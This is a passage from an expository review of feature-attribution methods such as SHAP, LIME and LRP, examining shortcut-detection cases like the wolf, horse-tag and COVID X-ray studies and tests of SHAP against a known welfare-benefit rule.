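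Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, add that the bar mixes up how large an effect is with how often it occurs. A feature that moves every output by 0.1 gets a bar of the same length as one that moves a tenth of them by 1 and the rest by 0. This difference may matter a lot to someone checking for a spurious signal, since a hospital's tag might appear on only a few images but determine the output for all of those.

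In their 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues introduced a richer summary plot, now usually called a beeswarm plot, with one dot per case in each feature's row. The dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows the feature value, from blue for low to red for high. In a model that predicted deaths among 9,932 people over 20 years, the plot showed that blood pressure had a large effect only for a minority with high readings, which a bar would have hidden. But readers cannot follow one person's dots from row to row, so combinations of features are hard to see, and the colour scale is too coarse to show an exact threshold.

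Both summary plots also leave features out. SHAP's software shows ten by default and ranks them by mean absolute value, which favours common effects over rare large ones. Bench-Capon's rule uses twelve features, so the default plot would omit at least two of them even for a perfect network. If a network failed to learn one of the rule's conditions, the features it ignored would rank near the bottom or be omitted, as the noise features would.

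The dependence plot focuses on one feature. Each dot is again a case, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Of the standard plots, this one is best suited to finding a distorted condition. If the benefit network accepted women from age 45 instead of 60, the dots for women should jump at 45, as long as the plotted cases included women both younger and older than 45.

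A dependence plot shows other features only as vertical spread among the dots. When Lundberg and colleagues coloured the dots by age in a plot for the mortality model, they could see that the same blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people.

The patient-distance condition is a harder test. Suppose a model applies only this condition, and that in the background data half the spouses are in-patients and half of each group live near the hospital. Knowing only the distance or only the type of patient leaves the expected output at 0.5. Adding the second feature moves the output to 1 or 0. Averaged over both orders of adding the features, each scores 0.25 if the applicant meets the condition and −0.25 otherwise.

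SHAP therefore gives weight to a pair of features that Bench-Capon's inversion could not detect. But the dependence plot for distance shows two flat bands of dots, at 0.25 and −0.25, with no jump at 50 miles. Colouring the dots by patient type would show that the two groups swap bands at 50 miles, but to make that plot the user has to suspect the connection or try many pairs of features. The 2018 paper also defined SHAP interaction values, which separate the joint effect of each pair from the effects of single features, but they give the user a table of scores to read for every case.

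### What the papers promised

Ribeiro and colleagues said explanations would help users decide whether to trust an output, choose between models and repair a bad one. In their opening example, a doctor sees that a model diagnosed flu because of sneezing and a headache, and can then decide whether to believe it. In another, a model has learned to use patient ID numbers, which would be very hard to spot from the outputs alone but easy if the ID appeared in the explanation. They write that users judge such explanations with "prior knowledge about the application domain".

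Some tests in the 2016 LIME paper assumed that users had domain knowledge. One simulation, using book and DVD reviews, marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and assumed that users could identify them. The simulated users did well with LIME. This supports the claim that LIME displays the features a model relies on, but it doesn't show that a real person would recognise the bad ones. The paper also reports tests with real people, the most famous of which used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

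Lundberg and Lee wrote that understanding a model's output creates "appropriate user trust", suggests improvements and helps people understand the process being modelled. Their user studies tested only whether explanations matched the way people assign credit. In one, 30 people were given a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They divided the credit for a score of 2 between the symptoms. In the other, 52 different people divided prize money among three men. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or a third method.

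These participants knew the rule before they assigned any credit, because Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match one from people who understand the model. Their answers therefore don't show whether someone could work out the rule from the attributions. In the sickness example, each symptom has a SHAP value of 1, even though removing either symptom would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5.

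Bach and colleagues likewise expected a "human expert" to check their heat maps. Sundararajan and colleagues hoped that integrated gradients would help people debug networks and extract rules from them, but noted that the method does not address interactions between features or the logic a network uses.

### What has changed by 2026

According to Rawal and colleagues, LIME and SHAP remain the most common explanation methods in practice. The basic plots look much as they did in 2018, but SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list several software changes that affect how to read them. Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, users can remove the beeswarm row that adds up all the features not shown separately. Without that row, the plot doesn't show how much those features matter together. The same version allows custom styles for bar plots, so reading the legend is safer than relying on the familiar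 red and blue.

For tree models, version 0.47 also changed the default handling of absent features. If the user supplies background data, the software fills in values from it. Otherwise, it follows the branches of the trees and weights them by how many training cases went down each. Two analysts can therefore get different scores for the same model and case if only one supplies background data. SHAP's developers suggest using 100 to 1,000 random rows as the background.

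Readers also need to check the units of the scores. For a two-class model built with the tree library XGBoost, the default scores are in log-odds, so equal differences in score do not mean equal changes in probability. A score of 1 raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises 95 percent only to 98 percent. For some other classifiers, each class has its own set of scores. With two classes, one set is the negative of the other, so every bar in a single-case chart points the wrong way if the chart shows the wrong class. The summary bars are the same for both classes.

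When the background dataset is large, the software may use only a sample of it. Since version 0.52 (May 2026), it has logged a message when this happens. The analyst may notice the message, but someone who receives only the finished chart will not see it.

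## Flawed networks found with attributions, and later retests

Three well-known cases, involving pictures of wolves, pictures of horses, and chest X-rays, made feature attribution seem good at detecting bad reasoning. In each case the model relied on a spurious signal, the kind of flaw that a reader with only common knowledge is most likely to recognise.

### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on image features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

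The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. The classifier was right about eight and wrong about a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had named snow or the background.

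| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, though no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without them. The two mistakes were a strong hint, and 12 students had named snow before they saw any explanation. All the students knew that snow is not part of a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited students with machine-learning training so that they would also know what a spurious correlation was.

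A less famous experiment from the same paper is better evidence, because the flaw came from real data and the participants were not machine-learning experts. Two classifiers sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. One learned from the raw messages, including headers and authors' names that happened to predict the topic. The other learned from messages after the researchers had removed many of these words. The first scored 94.0 percent on the ordinary test but only 57.3 percent on a new set of web pages about religion, while the second scored 88.6 and 69.0 percent. Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion saw explanations from both classifiers, and most chose the one that did better on the web pages.

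In a follow-up, workers deleted words that they thought should not matter. Three rounds took about 11 minutes in all, and the retrained classifiers did better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. Ribeiro and colleagues add that participants in an earlier study had not noticed the problems in the newsgroup data even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes. So the explanations seem to have revealed something that the mistakes alone did not. But the workers still had to know that message headers are unrelated to religion.

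### The tag on the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two models trained on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the local textures of an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. They did about equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6 and 80.5 percent respectively.

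The researchers drew heat maps for both models with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. On some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the photograph's source. The researchers then searched the dataset and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Nobody had noticed the tags when the benchmark was set up.

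They then cut the tag out of the horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's prediction and heat map hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier classified the car as a horse. These edits show, without depending on LRP, that the classifier relied on the tag.

The same problem can affect neural networks, although the earlier flawed model was not one. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a network to pick out the horse pictures as anomalies among ordinary images. Its heat maps also highlighted the tags, along with bars, grids and fences.

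Lapuschkin and colleagues needed very little knowledge to call the tag a flaw, since anyone can see that it isn't part of a horse. Their network had a less obvious flaw of its own. To make the pictures square, the researchers had filled the borders by repeating the outermost pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only when a program grouped the maps by similarity. They knew that a border strip isn't part of an aeroplane, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the miss. They probably missed it because a blue strip at the edge of an aeroplane picture looks like sky.

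In a third example from the paper, a network playing video pinball scored better than humans by nudging the table, and its heat maps gave no weight to the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe this as cheating by the standards of real pinball, but accept that it was a rational way to maximise the score. Whether the network's reasoning was flawed depends on the reader's standard, because the heat map is the same on either view.

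Samek and Müller's *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) used the horse classifier to argue that explanations help find "Clever Hans" models. The name comes from a horse that seemed able to count but was reading its master's reactions.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied the methods of several published COVID-19 detectors. They used 408 X-rays from figures in scientific papers and other online sources as positive cases, and took negative cases from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

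The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on Spanish X-rays and badly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative cases came from more similar sources.

To find out what the networks were using, the team applied expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images instead of using a single baseline. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

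The team tested the letters' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The odds of COVID-19 that the network gave fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. The team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison. None had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four had a larger effect on the negative one. They also tested the shoulders, which tended to sit higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700.

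DeGrave and colleagues had much more domain knowledge than the wolf and horse cases required. Most people could see that lettering should not decide a diagnosis, but far fewer would know that radiologists do not routinely use the diaphragm or the outline of the heart to assess COVID-19. The team also knew how the datasets had been put together. They already knew that the networks failed on data from elsewhere, and the attributions helped to explain why.

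Attributions can still add to what an outside test shows. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets, so a network that relied on position would keep some of its accuracy in the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, a smaller share than one would infer from the outside test alone.

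Heat maps are less suited to finding shortcuts that aren't in a particular part of the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found, without using attributions, that image sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a public collection of X-rays. Three collections curated by medical professionals did not have this problem. Sharpness, like the sepia tone of the "retro" photographs, is a property of the whole image, so a heat map might not highlight anything suspicious.

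### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In all three cases, evidence other than the attribution showed that the model relied on the signal. But an auditor with only the heat map also needs to know how often attributions highlight a tag that the model ignores.

The minimum check on faithfulness is to replace a network's weights with random numbers, and it is indirectly relevant here. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights layer by layer, from the output back towards the input, and drew a new heat map at each stage. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network to memorise them. A faithful method should produce different maps for this network than for one that learned the real labels.

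Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients had mixed results. The positive and negative scores were soon scrambled, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised much of the network. A viewer could easily miss the change on a heat map that shows only the size of each score and not its sign, as many do.

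Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. Its output looked much like some of the heat maps. This helps explain why an unfaithful map can look convincing. The object in a photograph usually has clear edges, so a map of edges seems to highlight the object.

Researchers later questioned how to interpret the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. On images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed the test as well as plain gradients did.

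Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the horse study, made two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). First, the test favours noisy methods. Pure noise gets an excellent score because one noisy map never resembles the next. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the upper layers cannot use it, whatever their weights, so a faithful map should give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than integrated gradients.

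These are good reasons not to rank methods by this test, but Binder and colleagues still accept that an explanation should depend on the weights. The test's main limitation for an auditor is that it compares a trained network with a ruined one, whereas the auditor has to distinguish between two working networks, one of which uses the tag.

### Watermarked cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Feature salience*. They created three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures, varying which pictures had a pale, translucent watermark. In the class-linked version, 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks, a standard type for images, on each version.

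They measured performance by the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. The class-linked networks scored 0.92 on new pictures with the same link, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on all three versions. Therefore, only the class-linked networks had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut.

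The researchers then took new pictures, made a copy of each with the watermark, and explained every network's output for both versions. They used integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, an older method called deconvolution, and Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients. One LRP version, LRP-αβ, had the same settings that the horse study used to analyze its neural network. Their baseline was a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector.

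Their main measure was relative importance, which is the average size of the scores on the watermark's pixels divided by the average size over the whole picture. A value of 1 means that the watermark's pixels count no more than the average pixel. The table gives the average relative importance for dog pictures with the watermark.

| Method | Class-linked in training | Balanced in training | Absent from training |
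|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |
| Laplace filter (no model) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

For the same dog pictures without the watermark, all the values lay between 0.97 and 1.24. Every method thus highlighted the watermark when it was there, whether or not the network had learned to use it. Across all the pictures, the presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variance in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark was linked to a class or balanced across classes in training explained only 2 to 3 percent. With the third group of networks included, training explained 8 to 31 percent. But that group, which was trained without watermarks, had the highest values, so an auditor who looked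 for the highest watermark importance would have suspected those networks.

Some of those high scores may be faithful. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half the pictures had a watermark, so the unfamiliar mark did affect their outputs. But being disturbed by a new mark is a different fault from having learned it as a shortcut, and the heat map does not distinguish between them. (The watermark might also matter to a balanced network as a suppressor, a feature that says nothing about the answer but helps the network to read other features.)

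The figure of 2 to 3 percent also makes the methods look somewhat worse than they are, because it includes pictures without a watermark, where the type of training made almost no difference. For watermarked dog pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that the type of training explains about a fifth of the variance for LRP-αβ and about an eighth for integrated gradients. The maps therefore contain some information about what the networks learned, but it is of little use to someone with a single network, who cannot tell whether a value of 1.8 is high or normal.

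### Inverted colours and changed lightness

The watermark was both bright and full of sharp edges. To separate these properties, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures looked the same, and the networks performed about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for the class-linked and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present.

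This can happen when an attribution method uses a baseline of zero. If a model multiplies a pixel's value *x* by a weight *w*, the pixel's score is *wx*, so a white pixel with the value 1 scores *w*. After the reversal, the white pixel has the value 0 and scores 0, although the model treats the picture exactly as before. The score changes because the zero baseline now represents white instead of black. Clark and colleagues used a zero baseline for Gradient SHAP, so the choice of baseline probably explains at least part of this result.

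Their other experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures. They took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the class-linked version, they darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. A third version had normal lightness. Networks trained on the class-linked version again learned a shortcut. They scored 0.97 on pictures with the same link and 0.64 on balanced ones.

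Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the researchers had trained the network. If the scores had reflected the shortcut, darkening should have mattered as much as lightening, because each indicated one of the classes. Only deconvolution fit this pattern. For networks trained on pictures whose lightness was linked to their class, it gave lightness more importance in both darkened and lightened pictures, and it showed no noticeable difference for the other networks.

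### What is left of the horse case

The finding about the Fisher vector classifier still holds, because the evidence for it comes from the edited pictures. The 2019 study also offers some evidence in favor of LRP. When the neural network received the same tagged picture, its heat map highlighted the horse and rider. In that instance, the maps differed between a model that used the tag and one that did not. But the comparison was not controlled, because the models were of different types and required different LRP rules.

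A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut, but it doesn't establish one. Clark and colleagues go further, concluding that attributions mainly reflect the visible properties of the test image and that researchers should re-examine earlier successes. Their evidence is strong for the networks they tested, but they used one basic design and left the attribution methods at their default settings. They acknowledge that other designs might give a more nuanced picture.

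Comparing several networks seems to work better than reading a single map. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, averaged attributions over named parts of many pictures, such as "mane" or "watermark". They trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with watermarks on varying shares of the zebra pictures. The watermark's rank among the parts changed with that share. They also compared two networks that recognised activities such as climbing and diving. In the network trained on more varied backgrounds, the person had more importance and the rock or water generally had less. Both results fit the small but consistent difference that Clark and colleagues found between class-linked and balanced networks. An auditor using this approach needs a second network for comparison and must know which parts of a picture ought to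 matter.

### Brain scans and tables

The best method also depends on the type of image. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) tested attributions against a known right answer, using about 45,000 brain scans. They trained networks to predict a measurement of one brain region, such as its volume, after statistically removing what that measurement shared with the rest of the brain. When they deleted the region from the scans, the networks could no longer predict the measurement, so a faithful map had to highlight that region.

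In Siegel and colleagues' tests on brain scans, Grad-CAM often missed the right region. LRP with standard rules highlighted large areas elsewhere, apparently because it responded to high-contrast structures such as the fluid-filled ventricles. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image, consistently located the right region. On ordinary photographs, however, LRP and Grad-CAM did better than SmoothGrad. Clark and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, so some method could still be faithful on a given kind of image. But Siegel and colleagues could identify the best method only because they had built tasks with known answers.

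They also trained a network to estimate people's ages from brain scans, a case where the correct attributions were not known, and compared its attributions for patients with multiple sclerosis and for healthy people. LRP indicated that the network relied more on the ventricles in the patients, while SmoothGrad indicated that it relied on them less. The maps came from the same network and scans, and nothing in them showed which method was right.

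Knowing the anatomy isn't enough to tell whether an attribution map is wrong, because many brain measurements rise and fall together. A network could, for example, estimate the size of the hippocampus from the size of the ventricles. If the map highlights the ventricles, the network may be using them, or it may be measuring the hippocampus directly and the map may be wrong. Siegel and colleagues had to remove the shared variation from their measurements to rule out the possibility that the network was using such indirect cues.

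Much of the evidence against faithfulness concerns images, and not all of it applies to tables of features such as age and savings. Tables have no edges or bright patches, and SHAP for tables usually takes its reference values from background data instead of using zero. Reversing the scale in the linear example then doesn't change the score, because the weight and the difference from the average both change sign. A zero baseline would also be a problem in a table, because it would compare the 84-year-old benefit applicant with a newborn with no savings.

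## SHAP and LIME tested against a known rule, 2021

The fictional welfare benefit is a good test of feature attribution on tabular data because its features have plain names and its rule determines the correct answer in every case. Steging and colleagues used it in two linked studies in 2021. In one, they repeated Bench-Capon's experiment with modern software and measured how well the networks had learned two of the six conditions. In the other, they applied SHAP and LIME to see whether the explanations revealed the faults they had measured.

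### Repeating the 1993 experiment

Bench-Capon's paper left out details such as the training method, so Steging and colleagues kept his three network layouts and chose common settings for the rest. They trained networks on 2,400 cases, as he had, and also on 50,000, in case 2,400 had been too few. They repeated the process 50 times, with new data each time, and averaged the results.

To measure a single condition, the researchers built test sets in which only that condition decides the answer. Every applicant in the age-gender set meets the other five conditions. Ages rise in steps of five years, and each combination of age and gender occurs 1,000 times, for a total of 40,000 cases. The patient-distance set has the same design, with distances in steps of five miles for the spouses of in-patients and out-patients.

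A network that had learned nothing could score 50 percent on the patient-distance set by giving everyone the same answer, because half the applicants are eligible. It could score 57.5 percent on the age-gender set by refusing everyone, because 42.5 percent are eligible. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of networks with one hidden layer. The larger networks had similar scores.

| | Type A tests | Type B tests | Age-gender | Patient-distance |
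|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2,400 type A cases | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| Trained on 2,400 type B cases | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| Trained on 50,000 type A cases | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| Trained on 50,000 type B cases | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |
| Approving everyone | 50 | 50 | 42.5 | 50 |
| Refusing everyone | 50 | 50 | 57.5 | 50 |

After training on 2,400 type A cases, the networks approved almost everyone in the patient-distance set. With 50,000 type A cases they did better, but still badly, despite 99.8 percent accuracy on the ordinary test. At that accuracy, they refused at most 0.4 percent of the eligible applicants, so nearly all their errors on the dedicated sets must be wrong approvals. This implies that they approved about 69 percent of the applicants who were too young and 71 percent of those who lived at the wrong distance.

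The networks trained on 50,000 type B cases learned both conditions well and got the pension ages right, but they did slightly worse on type A tests than the networks trained on 50,000 type A cases. A developer choosing by accuracy on type A tests would therefore pick the networks with the worse rationale.

### What the bars showed

For the explanation study, Steging and colleagues took 500 cases from a separate type A test set. They drew a SHAP summary plot for each network, showing the 20 features with the highest average impact. LIME has no built-in way to combine explanations, so they read ten single-case LIME charts for each of the 12 combinations of network layout and training data. Nothing in these 120 charts contradicted the SHAP plots.

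If a network had learned the rule, the 12 relevant features should have long bars and the 52 noise features short ones. Most of the relevant features had long bars in all four published plots, and the plots differed mainly in the features below these.

| Training data | Patient type | Distance | Gender | Patient-distance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A cases | Not in top 20 | About the same as noise | Not in top 20 | 50.05 |
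| 2,400 type B cases | High | High | Low | 85.77 |
| 50,000 type A cases | High | High | Low | 64.44 |
| 50,000 type B cases | High | High | Above noise | 97.17 |

SHAP revealed flawed reasoning in the network trained on 2,400 type A cases. Two features that the rule requires were missing from the SHAP plot, and distance had no more impact than noise. Steging and colleagues consider this evidence of SHAP's value, because picking out the relevant features from 64 is not trivial.

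SHAP did not expose the flaw in the network trained on 50,000 type A cases. Patient type and distance ranked high, although the network wrongly approved most applicants who failed the condition that combines them. Only gender had a low bar, which the rule itself could explain, since gender matters only between the ages of 60 and 65. On these three features, the plot looked much like the one for the network trained on 2,400 type B cases, which had learned the patient-distance condition far better. Steging and colleagues concluded that it is "possible to know what is important without knowing why". In *Responsible AI*, a talk on this work, Steging (2022) warned more strongly that explanations "can incorrectly suggest a sound rationale".

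### What the successful detection required

Even the success depended on knowing which features should matter. The plot for 2,400 type A cases showed 20 of the 64 features. Of the 44 it left out, 42 were noise and were correctly omitted. The other two were gender and patient type, and nothing in the plot distinguished them from the other 42. Ten of the 20 features shown were noise, so an auditor who trusted the ranking would also have mistaken some irrelevant features for relevant ones.

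However, the auditor would not have needed to know the whole rule. Someone who knew only that the benefit treats in-patients and out-patients differently could have noticed that patient type was missing. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is knowledge of relevance, and it is much easier to get than the exact distances.

An auditor might also have learned something by comparing networks. If she had retrained the network on 50,000 cases, she would have seen patient type and distance rise in the ranking, and might have inferred that the earlier network had missed something. She would then have preferred the retrained network, which was also unsound, and nothing further in the plot would have shown her this.

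Gender is harder to interpret. One would expect a short bar if a network ignored gender, but also if it used gender correctly, since so few cases depend on it. Only someone who knows the two pension ages can tell how short the bar should be.

### Faults behind the long bars

Rijsbosch, in *Responsible AI*, a bachelor's thesis from Groningen (2021), ran a separate replication and built a dedicated test set for each of the six conditions. After training on 2,400 type A cases, the network with one hidden layer scored as follows:

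| Condition | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Age-gender | 59.15 |
| Contributions | 76.87 |
| Spouse | 84.48 |
| Absence | 85.18 |
| Capital | 78.77 |
| Patient-distance | 50.53 |

So the network had not properly learned even the spouse condition, which depends on a single yes-or-no fact. If nearly all the errors were wrong approvals, the network approved about three in ten applicants who met every other condition but weren't the patient's spouse. This supports the suspicion that Bench-Capon's networks added up evidence for and against an applicant instead of applying each condition strictly.

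Rijsbosch drew a SHAP summary plot for the network with three hidden layers, which had much the same scores. The yes-or-no features and capital had a strong impact, while distance and patient type had less impact than one of the noise features. An auditor who knew the rule would have found that the patient-distance condition was missing, but would have had no reason to suspect the spouse condition, because the spouse feature had a long bar in the plot.

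Rijsbosch also invented a childcare benefit, loosely modelled on the Dutch one, with six conditions, 15 relevant features and 85 noise features. The inspiration was a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities, using a self-learning risk model, wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud. A network trained on 28,000 cases, in which refused applicants could fail several conditions, reached 98.6 percent accuracy. On tests dedicated to single conditions, it scored only 62.9 percent for nationality and residence permits and 69.2 percent for childcare hours and rates, where a constant answer would have scored 50 percent. Yet the SHAP plot showed the network using every relevant feature.

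Rijsbosch then retrained the network on cases in which each refused applicant failed exactly one condition. The two scores rose to 90.9 and 94.8 percent, but the new plot looked worse in one respect. The number of childcare hours and whether the applicant worked now had hardly any impact. An auditor who counted relevant features would have preferred the less sound network. (The noise bars did get shorter, which would have been a hint in the right direction.)

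Rijsbosch concludes that explanations like these are useful only to someone with complete domain knowledge. That is too strong when a network ignores a feature, because an auditor who knows that the feature matters can notice its absence. The conclusion is closer to the truth when a network uses a feature wrongly.

### Different rules with the same bars

A bar in a summary plot measures how much a feature moves the output, regardless of whether it moves the output in the right cases. A simple model shows how much this can hide. Suppose that the model uses only distance and approves everyone who lives less than *t* miles from the hospital, and that applicants' distances range evenly from 0 to 100 miles. It then approves a share *p* = *t*/100 of them, so its average output is *p*. Each approved applicant has a SHAP value of 1 − *p*, and each refused applicant has −*p*. The mean absolute value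 is

p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p).

A threshold of 50 miles gives a bar of 0.50, while thresholds of 40 and 60 miles both give 0.48. A reader would not notice so small a change, or be able to tell from the bar whether the threshold was too low or too high. The same formula applies to a model that uses only a woman's age, if ages also range evenly from 0 to 100. The correct threshold of 60 gives a bar of 0.48, and the faulty threshold of 45 that Bench-Capon found gives a longer one, 0.495.

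The problem is worse for the patient-distance condition. In the earlier example of a model that applies only this condition, with all four combinations of distance and patient type equally common, distance had a SHAP value of 0.25 or −0.25. Reversing the rule swaps the signs but leaves the bar at 0.25. SHAP's documentation includes worked examples of small models of this either-or type, as well as models that require both of two features or at least one. The same method gives the values below for distance under four rules.

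| Spouses the model approves | Near, in-patient | Near, out-patient | Far, in-patient | Far, out-patient | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near in-patients and far out-patients (correct) | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Far in-patients and near out-patients (reversed) | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Near in-patients only | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
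| All except near out-patients | −0.125 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

Patient type also has a bar of 0.25 under each rule. The four summary plots would be identical, although one model is always right, one is always wrong and two are right three times out of four.

An ordinary accuracy test would immediately reveal the reversed rule. In the full benefit, a network with this fault would classify every eligible applicant as ineligible, and its accuracy would fall to about 50 percent.

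A shifted threshold is much harder to catch. Take a network that applies the whole rule correctly, except that it accepts out-patients' spouses from 40 miles instead of 50. In type A data, a twelfth of all cases fail the patient-distance condition by design. About a tenth of those involve an out-patient's spouse who lives between 40 and 50 miles away, and about 0.54 percent of these applicants meet the other five conditions in the 2021 version of the data. The error rate is therefore

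1/12 × 1/10 × 0.0054 ≈ 0.000045,

or about one error in 22,000 cases. On the patient-distance set, by contrast, the network would get 5 percent of cases wrong.

The network trained on 50,000 type A cases clearly had a larger fault than this, but the same reasoning can explain its plot. A model that rejected an in-patient's spouse only beyond 85 miles and an out-patient's spouse only within 15 would score about 65 percent on the patient-distance set, close to the measured 64.4. With no other conditions, distance would have a bar of 0.21 and patient type one of 0.075, compared with 0.25 each under the correct rule. A feature that the model did not use would have a bar of zero. Both features could therefore rank well above the noise even though the model had learned little of the condition.

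Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove more generally that a feature's SHAP ranking need not match the direction of its effect. In their example, the output depends on the square of a feature, so high and low values both raise the output. SHAP ranks the feature as important, but the best straight line through its effect is flat. They propose fitting a linear model to the original model's outputs and reporting a coefficient for each top feature, along with how well the linear model fits.

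This would add little here. For the distance rule, the standardised coefficient is −√(3p(1 − p)), which is about −0.85 for thresholds of both 40 and 60 miles. For the either-or rule, both coefficients and the fit are zero. An auditor would see from the poor fit that the coefficients shouldn't be relied on, but the fit would be equally poor for the correct rule and the reversed one.

### Dependence plots and interaction values

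A defender of SHAP can reply that the summary plot leaves out most of what SHAP computes. The four rules have the same bars, but their SHAP values differ from case to case. A dependence plot for distance, with the dots coloured by patient type, would distinguish all four. In the simple distance model, it would also show the threshold as a jump at 40 miles. Steging and colleagues published only bar charts, so their results are stronger evidence against displaying SHAP values that way than against the values themselves.

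SHAP interaction values, which isolate the joint effect of each pair of features, go further. Lundberg and colleagues define the interaction value of features *i* and *j* as

Φᵢⱼ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2(M − 1)!)] × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that contains neither feature. The last bracket measures how much the effect of learning both values differs from the sum of their separate effects. The 2 in the denominator splits the joint effect equally between the features. Subtracting all of a feature's interaction values from its SHAP value leaves its main effect.

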